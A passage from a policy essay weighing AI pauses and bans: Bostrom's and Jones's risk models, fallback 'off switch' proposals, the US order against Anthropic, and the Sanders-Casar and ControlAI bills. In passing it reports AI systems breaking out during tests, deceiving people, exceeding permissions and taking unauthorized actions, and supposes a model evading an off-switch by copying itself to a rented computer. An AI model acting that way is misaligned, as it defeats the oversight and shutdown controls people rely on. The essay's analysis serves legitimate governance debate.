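In his simplest model, the average person lives 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at launch, launching it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

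Those limits compare launching immediately with never launching, so they apply to a permanent ban, not a pause. The results below on pauses come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom assumes that the risk falls each year as safety research advances and calculates the wait that would give people now alive the most years of life on average.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
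|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, a long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is fast, most of the work is soon done, and waiting longer adds little. If research makes no progress, waiting doesn't make AI safer, and people die in the meantime of causes that AI might have prevented.

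One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look worse than it is. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that 2.5% of them die each year, starting now. The actual figure is 0.7%, because the world has many young people whose risk of death will stay low for decades. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year cuts it by two points. That is easily worth it by the simple arithmetic, but it only about breaks even at Bostrom's death rate. With the actual death rate in his formula, the best wait rises from eight months to about twelve years. Twelve years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait would still be several years.

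The results also depend on values. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours launching at once. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the model again favours launching at once.

Bostrom doesn't treat any of this as a policy recommendation. He tentatively advises developing AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He opposes a long early moratorium, but a short late pause is close to what supporters of a fallback halt want.

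### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economic growth is a weaker reason than medicine to accept the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones shows why with a model in which AI raises growth from 2% a year to 10% but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He asks how large that risk could be before a society should refuse to take it.

How much risk the society should accept depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income improves life by about the same amount, the society should accept a risk of up to 35%. Economists often assume that the value falls faster, so that even unlimited wealth could improve life only by a finite amount. On one standard version of that assumption, the acceptable risk is 4.9%, and it would rise only to 7.1% if everyone became infinitely rich immediately.

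If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A rich person gains little from more money compared with another century of life. The lower prices and higher productivity that ITIF promises alongside medical breakthroughs should therefore count for little against a serious risk of extinction. The case for accepting such a risk rests mainly on medicine, and AI that a ban would allow might provide some of the same treatments. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from narrower systems could justify a much longer wait.

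Jones's acceptable risks, like Bostrom's 97%, come from comparing using AI with never using it. He notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers spending more on safety while development continues. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He allows for the chance that much of the money would achieve little, and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP every year is usually justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

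This supports ITIF's view that safety work should proceed alongside development, but only if governments and companies pay for far more of it. The exceptions in Jones's model are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If the risk were high and researchers needed time more than money, a halt could reduce the risk in ways that a larger budget could not.

### Who counts, and who consents

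In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom attacks Bostrom for counting only people now alive. Bostrom himself argued in 2013 that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people might live in the future. By that estimate, cutting the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify a year's delay that led to 60 million deaths.

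Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, explicitly leaves future people for later work. One defence of this in the online discussion is that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument from future generations goes too far, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people today, and that democratic governments can't adopt it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes.

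Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, either. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this again assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If a halt only postpones longer lives, a society that cares about the distant future loses little by waiting.

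Haggstrom also objects that a company launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life without their consent, while a heart patient chooses to risk only her own. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. A dying woman of 85 might reasonably accept a 20% risk that her 20-year-old grandson would be foolish to take. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The majority could then overrule the dying woman and deny her a chance of rescue, but a launch without consent could kill people who had never agreed to the risk.

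### Overhang

A halt can stop people from training stronger models without stopping them from developing better chips and methods. Bostrom warns that this would build up an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that could cause a sudden jump in AI capability once the halt ended. Society would also have had no practice with the intermediate systems.

If better chips and methods cut the cost of training to a quarter each year, a developer could get about a thousand times as much training from the same budget after a five-year halt. After a six-month halt, it could get only twice as much, so this is mainly a problem with long halts.

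Governments could raise the permitted limit in steps and test the new models at each one. This would prevent the jump in capabilities, provided that nobody exceeded the limit as it rose. Governments could also restrict chips and research, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would leave a smaller overhang. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to choose between a narrow ban that becomes more dangerous to lift over time and a broad one that forbids much more ordinary work.

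### Power and surveillance

A ban gives power to whoever enforces it. Bostrom worries most about a national moratorium that exempts the armed forces. AI research would then move from companies into secret military programmes, with less public oversight and more attention to weapons. Leaders who controlled the only advanced AI might use it against their own citizens.

Even partial restrictions raise this suspicion. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that LeCun called the block a tool of power and compared it to banning the printing press. He accepted limits for safety but not limits meant to stop knowledge from spreading.

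Supporters of a ban can reply that a race would also concentrate power, since the winner would own the strongest AI and might be accountable to nobody. This is a good reply only if the ban binds governments as well as companies, so that the government enforcing it cannot keep its own AI laboratory.

The surveillance needed to enforce a moratorium would probably grow over time. Inspectors could begin with the few enormous data centres that can train the strongest models. But if the number of chips needed for a training run fell by three quarters each year, a run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about a hundred after five years, and inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices. Bostrom thinks a worldwide enforcement system might eventually lead to totalitarian government. However, the number of chips needed would also fall without a moratorium. If anyone with a hundred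 chips could build something capable of killing millions, governments would want to watch those chips whether or not they had ever halted development. A moratorium makes the surveillance start earlier, but it might also give governments time to find less intrusive methods.

### A temporary ban that becomes permanent

Bostrom suggests that a society might postpone launching superintelligence each time the date arrived, as swimmers often put off getting into cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even though the old and sick would be worse off. Competition would normally end such delays, but a strictly enforced worldwide ban would eliminate it.

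The Sanders bill would make its ban on superintelligence permanent from the start. A later Congress could repeal it, but the law would not require anyone to reconsider. If superintelligence could eventually be made safe, a ban that lasted forever would cause a terrible loss, far greater than the loss calculated for a single year's delay.

If a halt expired unless legislators renewed it, the burden would fall on those who wanted to continue it. This would keep the halt from continuing out of habit, but a deadlocked legislature could let it lapse while AI was still dangerous. The fear that a halt would become permanent is therefore a better objection to bans with no end date or conditions for lifting them than to halts in general.

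### Safety research that needs stronger models

A moratorium might stop the safety research it is meant to allow time for, because researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist. Bostrom expects this research to speed up sharply once developers have an AGI to study. In one scenario, researchers cut the risk by 5% a year for the five years beforehand, removing less than a quarter of it, then remove about half of the remaining risk in the first 16 months with the finished system. If those rates are right, an early halt would fall in the years when safety research is least productive.

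The rates are guesses that nobody has been able to test yet. A halt would also leave researchers with today's models, which still deceive people and exceed their permissions. Finding out why would give safety researchers years of work, although some failures may appear only in stronger systems.

A more serious weakness of Bostrom's model is that it places the whole risk of catastrophe at launch, which assumes developers can safely study a finished AGI indefinitely. But the July break-in happened during a test. If a much stronger system could escape in the same way, the period of study before launch, when researchers would learn the most, might also be the most dangerous.

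### Developers a ban doesn't reach

*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the technology magazine Mindplex, predicts that if superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it," and that research will move to China, rogue states and criminals. ITIF likewise says that China would not stop just because the United States did.

Suppose the leading developer is careful and would launch with a 10% risk, while a rival two years behind would launch with a 20% risk. A ban that stopped only the leader would delay superintelligence by two years and double the risk. Such a ban would be worse than none unless the rival became much safer during the delay or was persuaded to stop too.

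The objection has much less force against a ban that binds every developer able to build such systems. The Sanders bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, so its sponsors recognise the problem, but the American ban would not depend on other countries joining. Criminals are a smaller worry for now, because training the strongest models requires huge data centres, but they would become a larger one if training became cheaper.

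Mindplex argues that a "good" superintelligence is the only real defence against a bad one. But developers would first have to learn how to make a good one, and rushing to finish before anyone who defies a ban would leave them less time to learn. The essay's author also opposes a ban because he or she believes that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, an objection that no safety measure could address.

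Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone and use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

He also warns against halting too early. If governments stopped development and nothing alarming was discovered, people might decide the halt had been pointless and refuse a second one when it was needed. Even repeated calls for a pause could discredit those who made them if no catastrophe followed.

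## The case for preparing a halt and using it only if needed

A government that halts AI development before the danger is clear may exhaust the public's patience, and one that waits may find that it has no way to stop. Supporters of a fallback halt would therefore create the means of stopping now and hold them in reserve. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this "building the brakes" in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

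Carlsmith's main argument is that competition between developers may not leave researchers enough time, at each stage of AI development, to make sure that people can control the next systems. AI assistants can speed up this work, but it will still take some time. Carlsmith thinks that people who admit that time may run short and still reject all restraint are in effect planning to die if it does.

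Carlsmith also thinks rival countries may find it easier to stop together than people assume. Suppose a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A country that has a working way to halt its own AI development can make its offer to stop more believable. None of this helps if one side's leaders don't believe in the danger, since they would race whatever the other side did.

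Carlsmith concedes to opponents of a moratorium that an international halt could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states, and build up an overhang. He thinks a halt of a few years is feasible but doubts that one could last for decades, mainly because AI methods keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. But a halt would probably slow this progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

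### MIRI's off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes MIRI's version of a prepared halt, called an "off switch". This means the technical, legal and institutional capacity for a legitimate authority to stop all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a group of countries. The switch could have several levels, so that governments could stop one kind of work for a few months without stopping everything. A first version might operate only inside the United States.

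The proposed halt would have three stages. If an emergency triggers it, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers, the first stage is to contain the damage. The second is a pause of months or years, which governments would enforce largely by controlling AI chips. If American developers had a long lead, the United States could pause alone while it negotiated with other countries. Otherwise, China would have to join from the start. The last stage is a moratorium that could run for decades or even centuries. People could still use narrow AI in biology and medicine, and governments would permit more as understanding improved. The moratorium would end once humanity had "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe.

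Barnett and Scher see the switch as the first step towards a halt they already want. They ask everyone else only to preserve the option, which they say should be uncontroversial. That is too optimistic, because governments would have to build much of the system for monitoring chips before anyone decided to halt, and people who fear surveillance would object from the start. Barnett and Scher do take abuse seriously, and see a middling risk that their own plan would lock the world into something like lasting authoritarian rule, the same risk they give light regulation. They also ask how to keep hackers, would-be dictators and hostile AI systems from seizing the switch. But nobody has designed the switch in detail yet, and its design is one of about 400 questions on their research agenda.

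### Anthropic's report on a possible pause

In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, also said it wanted a way to slow or stop AI development. Its paper *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet, but that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. The length of the tasks that leading models can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months.

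Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on 129 occasions picked because a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, which favoured the AI. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other occasions, when the human had chosen well, the models beat the human's choice only about a fifth of the time.

Anthropic wrote in the report that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause", and that it expected to do so if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) overstated this as a call for an industrywide pause. Anthropic wanted the extra time for "societal structures" as well as for safety research, which brings its proposal close to the idea of a suitable ecosystem. It accepted that a serious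 pause would need agreed rules for starting and ending it, and someone to apply them, but it didn't propose any.

In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, asks what a pause would have to achieve before work resumed. He wants to know how well researchers would have to understand their models, which institutions would have to exist, and who would check. Without such conditions, he argues, a pause merely defers the problem. This criticism is fair, and it matters especially for a halt held in reserve, because people who can't see how a halt would end have good reason to resist starting one. Anthropic could have offered draft conditions, even if several countries would have to negotiate the final ones.

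Hahn also points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before. That is a reason not to let Anthropic set the conditions, though it doesn't refute the proposal. Employees of several companies have since asked governments for help. They want the United States to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

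### Why a halt held in reserve might never start

Under the fallback policy, a halt begins when someone finds that people can't create a suitable ecosystem. Developers can always say the institutions are nearly ready, and the most convincing proof otherwise might be harm from systems already in use. Even plain failures can go unnoticed. A letter from Greg Casar's office notes that Anthropic began reviewing its test records for break-ins on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the review found three incidents. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold during a year-long inquiry, and the findings will be about the older systems.

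Delay is even worse with AI persons, because if a government decides that developers should not have created a person, that person still exists and has claims. A halt would protect future AI persons from being created into a society that would mistreat them, but it wouldn't settle how to treat those who already exist.

The people best placed to call for a halt may also profit from continuing. Anthropic once promised to stop developing its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that the company dropped this commitment in February, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but it would have been just as true when the company made the promise. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, later reviewed Anthropic's argument that there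 was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. The conclusion may still be right, but METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support it.

Stopping also becomes harder as people come to depend on AI. A hospital that has let its scheduling staff go can't easily switch off the software that replaced them. Hahn worries about a subtler dependence: regulators and analysts who use AI to weigh evidence may gradually lose the judgment they would need to govern AI. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

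Supporters of the fallback have a reply to each of these problems. Governments can set triggers that respond to early warning signs, before a disaster happens. They can give the decision to people with no stake in the AI companies. They can also stop only the training of stronger systems and leave existing products alone, so that hospitals, for example, keep their software. This last measure wouldn't work if the dangerous system were already in use, so governments would have to trigger the halt before its release.

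Carlsmith also wants regulators to decide at each new level of capability whether developers may proceed, rather than rely on a single decision. The standards should be ones that developers have a realistic chance of meeting. If people survived a mistake at one level, they could correct it at the next. He expects political will for a halt to grow as AI's effects become harder to deny.

### Powers to stop that already exist

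The US government has already forced a company to withdraw advanced AI. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off all its customers to be sure of complying. *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, links the order to reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats.

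The department relied on export-control law. Alan Rozenshtein explains in Lawfare that the department can send a company a letter requiring a licence immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

The restrictions ended in two steps. First, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed some American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 after he "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Then, on June 30, the department ended the order altogether, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

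The episode had a trigger, a decision-maker and an exit, but no public standard for starting or ending it. Rozenshtein argues that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using that power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects to any president holding such power alone and wants Congress to write clear rules. The order also applied only to the use of two finished models, so Anthropic remained free to train others.

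The US order to Anthropic shows how far existing law might stretch. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes the company's objection that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". For people who want the option of a halt, this suggests that American officials could stop releases by every leading American developer within hours, if the courts let them.

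Companies' own rules go further in that they can stop training. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller runs tested its safeguards. It let work resume one project at a time, giving priority to safety research. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks and restarted most of it once it had built a monitor to catch escape attempts by models. Some work stayed paused until people could review it.

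These partial restarts are good models for ending a halt, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to restart. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping all development. According to Scott Wiener's office, a group of state legislators wants the companies to negotiate a joint pacing agreement that third parties would verify.

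### What the policy would have to say

The trigger for the fallback policy needs to depend on both AI capability and missing institutions. A trigger based on capability alone would stop developers even when a suitable ecosystem existed, and one based on missing institutions alone would have stopped them years ago, when AI was much weaker. A legislature could therefore name a dangerous capability and the preparations that must be in place before any system has it. The capability might be making AI research five times as fast, an example from Barnett and Scher, though they suggest it as a test of which models are too dangerous to spread. The preparations could include independent monitors and an off-switch that works even if the system tries to evade it.

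A halt on creating AI persons needs a separate trigger that takes effect before training. It could apply to any project to build a system that combines lasting memory, freedom to choose its own goals and training to care about its own future. If a system of debatable personhood already exists when a halt begins, its developer should have to store it rather than delete it.

Carlsmith would make it illegal to take a dangerous next step until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. The certifier would not need to build or own any AI, just as aviation regulators don't build aircraft. Certification is harder to arrange between countries, because the evidence that a model is safe may reveal how its developer made it, and inspectors from a rival country could take that knowledge home. An international body might therefore find it easier to halt all such development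 than to certify individual models.

The exit condition also has to allow for the dangers of waiting. Carlsmith assumes, for illustration, a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, destroys humanity's future. Safe superhuman AI might remove that danger. Suppose a halt begins when the risk from AI is 10%, and safety research cuts it by two percentage points in the first year, one in the second, half a point in the third, and so on. In the sixth year, research would remove only about 0.06 points, less than that year's 0.1-point risk from other causes. On these numbers, the halt should end after five years, with a risk from AI of about 6% remaining.

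Many people would find that conclusion appalling. It follows only if somebody will eventually build superhuman AI and nobody finds a better line of research. If people could choose never to build it, the risk from other catastrophes would take about 60 years to reach the same 6%. Still, Carlsmith is right that demanding near-certainty can prolong a halt after it has stopped making anyone safer.

### One halt from trigger to exit

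Suppose a law names one capability (completing a month-long AI research project without help) and one preparation (a reliable off-switch). A commission whose members own no shares in AI companies can order a halt if it proves that a model has the capability and that the off-switch doesn't work.

In January a company finishes training a model. In February outside testers report that it can complete such projects. In an earlier trial of the off-switch, a weaker model had kept a copy of itself running on a rented computer, but the company blames a badly designed test. The commission hears evidence until July and then orders a halt. By then, if recent trends continue, the newest models can handle tasks nearly three times as long as those the January models could handle.

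The order stops companies from training stronger models, running larger teams of agents and publishing the weights of their best systems. Customers keep their existing products, and the order does not affect narrow programs for designing drugs or forecasting the weather. Researchers may use the new model in isolation to repair the off-switch.

The repair takes eight months. In March, two competing teams of testers try 200 times to help the model evade the new off-switch and fail every time. This is encouraging, but a switch that fails about 1.5% of the time could still pass 200 trials in a row. The commission therefore permits training up to a somewhat higher limit and requires new trials before any further increase.

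If the law put the burden of proof on the company, the company would have to show that the off-switch worked before it could train the January model.

| | Commission must prove danger | Company must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| January | Company finishes training the model | Commission refuses permission to train it, and repairs begin |
| July | Commission orders a halt, and repairs begin | Repairs continue |
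| September | Repairs continue | Off-switch passes, and training may begin |
| March | Off-switch passes, and one further step may begin | Commission decides on the next step |

If the company bears the burden of proof, the argument about the faulty test delays the company instead of the commission. The company wants to settle it quickly, so the repair starts six months earlier. However, its engineers can test the off-switch only on weaker models, so they might need more than eight months, and the commission should probably require another trial as soon as the stronger model exists. OpenAI already applies a small version of this rule. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

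The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. If tests of ten proposed models show that two are dangerous and three are safe, but are inconclusive for the other five, a commission that must prove danger will stop two models, while one that requires proof of safety will stop seven. If only one of the five unclear models is dangerous, the stricter rule prevents one more disaster but also holds up four harmless models. That is worthwhile if the disaster would be a permanent loss of control, but not if it would be a brief security breach. The stricter rule also requires a company to know before training whether it needs permission, although testers can measure what a model can do only once it exists.

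## Can a law define what may not be built?

A law restricting AI must specify which models need permission before training, so that companies know when to ask and prosecutors know what they have to prove. This is hard when nobody has yet built what the law forbids. Legislators sometimes avoid this problem by banning a physical step. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, for example, made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation, so no court had to decide what a clone was. Nobody knows which step in training would make an AI superhuman or turn it into a person, so drafters have to define the result or choose a measurable proxy for it.

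### Matching people or exceeding them

The central definition in Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems to have narrowed between the bill's announcement on September 3, 2026 and its introduction on September 23. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the introduced bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability.

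Suppose a regulator tests a model on the work of 100 occupations. The model is at least as good as a typical worker in 70 of them, clearly better in 45, and better than the best specialists in 15. It would probably be illegal under the summary's wording, because it matches people across a broad range of work, but it would be legal under the later wording, because it exceeds them in fewer than half the occupations. If next year's model beats typical workers in 60 occupations but the best specialists in only 25, its legal status will depend on which humans the regulator compares it with, which the reported wording doesn't specify.

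The result also depends on how the regulator divides up human work. A regulator who counts algebra, topology and number theory as three domains and nursing as one will find AI far more general than a regulator who counts mathematics as one domain and divides nursing into several. A law that listed the domains and named a standard of comparison would fix much of this, but developers could then avoid the restriction by making their systems fail particular tests.

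A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to what prohibitionists fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. The September 3 summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment, and "undermining" could cover a chatbot that writes effective propaganda.

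### The pause and the six traits

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines, according to Stan, as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to the September summary, companies would also be subject to the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.

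The condition for ending the pause therefore depends on the regulator, not on whether AI has become safer or society is better prepared for it. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department's staff, and a president could end it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

The bill's widest ban covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack. Roll Call also lists systems' ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing,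 possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and would bar companies from using one internally.

Some of these traits are common in harmless software. A poker program that bluffs, for example, is deceiving humans. The sponsors could answer that the ban covers only deception that could lead to superintelligence, but a defendant could argue that "could lead to" is too vague, since experts disagree about what leads to superintelligence. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The justices found that judges had no reliable way of telling which crimes qualified. The list of six traits makes the bill less vague, but only if Congress defines each of them narrowly.

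The ban on possession makes vagueness more dangerous. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A student who only wants help with her homework might download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) after reading that it is good at AI research. If the model has a banned trait, she might be guilty of reckless possession.

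### ControlAI's draft

The campaign group ControlAI drew up the UK bill, called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The clauses discussed here come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and may differ from those in the version introduced in September.

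The draft defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a highly intelligent system without that ability would be legal. Even an obedient system would be illegal if it had the ability, because the test covers what a system can do, regardless of its goals.

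A court could hardly wait for an AI to defeat the army, so the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- A precursor *resource* is a measurable input that superintelligence needs. The home secretary would have to name computing power as one. The largest suppliers would then record who was using it, how much they had and, as far as the supplier knew, what for.
- A precursor *skill* is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The four named skills are attacking computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system has a skill only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering their training data.
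- A precursor *accelerant* is a research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The one named in the draft is automated AI research, and deliberately pursuing it would be a crime.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked to develop superintelligence, or to help somebody else do so, could go to prison for life. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of producing or facilitating superintelligence, and that the developer either gave the risk too little thought or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

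The draft makes both points easier to prove. If the developer's work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk. If the developer had also ignored the relevant precautions, that would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. A developer could cite extra precautions it had taken, but not measures for managing a superintelligence once it was built. This exclusion follows from the prohibitionists' view that nobody should rely on containing such a system.

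A convicted company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate and normally destroy the relevant models, code and hardware.

| | Sanders-Casar bill | ControlAI's May draft |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could seriously damage UK security by overpowering or evading the state |
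| Computing power | Pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | No limit, but large suppliers must record their customers |
| Other dangerous abilities | Ban on any system with one of six traits | Precautions against improving four skills |
| Automated AI research | Ban on systems *able* to do it | Ban on *doing* it unless a person approves each stage |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
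| Penalty for companies | Forced dissolution | Fine of up to 10% of turnover, and destruction of the system |

The draft also includes a limited fallback halt. If a precursor skill reached or approached a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could order the developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. To renew the order, the home secretary would have to review the evidence and explain the reasons to Parliament. The trigger is mainly capability. The home secretary would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, but not whether society had built the institutions to cope with the system.

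Some of the drafting needs correcting. For instance, the provision that sets the penalty for ignoring the precautions cites a subsection about the home secretary's duty to review them instead of the one that creates the offence. Parliament could easily correct this, but a court would expect more careful drafting in a law that carries life sentences.

### Mathematicians and hackers

AI systems have now proved several famous theorems. In September, for example, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *Live Science* reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. Neither definition of superintelligence would cover a system merely because it could do this, since solving a mathematical problem doesn't show that the system beats people in most domains or that it threatens the police.

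The agents might still be illegal in the United States because of their other abilities. A system that can solve research problems in mathematics can probably also speed up AI research, and that ability is one of the six traits. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have recently been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. People could argue over whether this is "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also forbids the capacity to *automate* research, and Sanders and Casar said when they introduced it that today's models can do that.

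Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. That seems right, though the sponsors might not regard it as a mistake, because they want to stop advanced AI while a regulator writes the rules, and the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But the bill's title and central definition suggest a ban on something that doesn't exist yet. If the traits are already common, the precursor clause bans much of what the charter system is supposed to license.

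Hacking is a clearer case. The UK AI Security Institute reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. But the models worked without human help, and an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

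Under the American bill, both models would almost certainly have a banned trait. Under ControlAI's draft, they would have the precursor skill of attacking computers, but that alone would not make them illegal, because breaking into a company network doesn't prove that a model could disable the British army. A prosecutor would instead ask how the developer had produced the improvement. If the developer had set out to make a better hacker, that could count as intentionally facilitating superintelligence. If the skill was a by-product of better programming, the court would presume a substantial risk, but the developer could escape conviction by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

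The draft doesn't apply to activities carried out wholly abroad, so OpenAI would have a simpler defence if it had done all the work in America. Google DeepMind would find that defence harder to make because its headquarters are in London.

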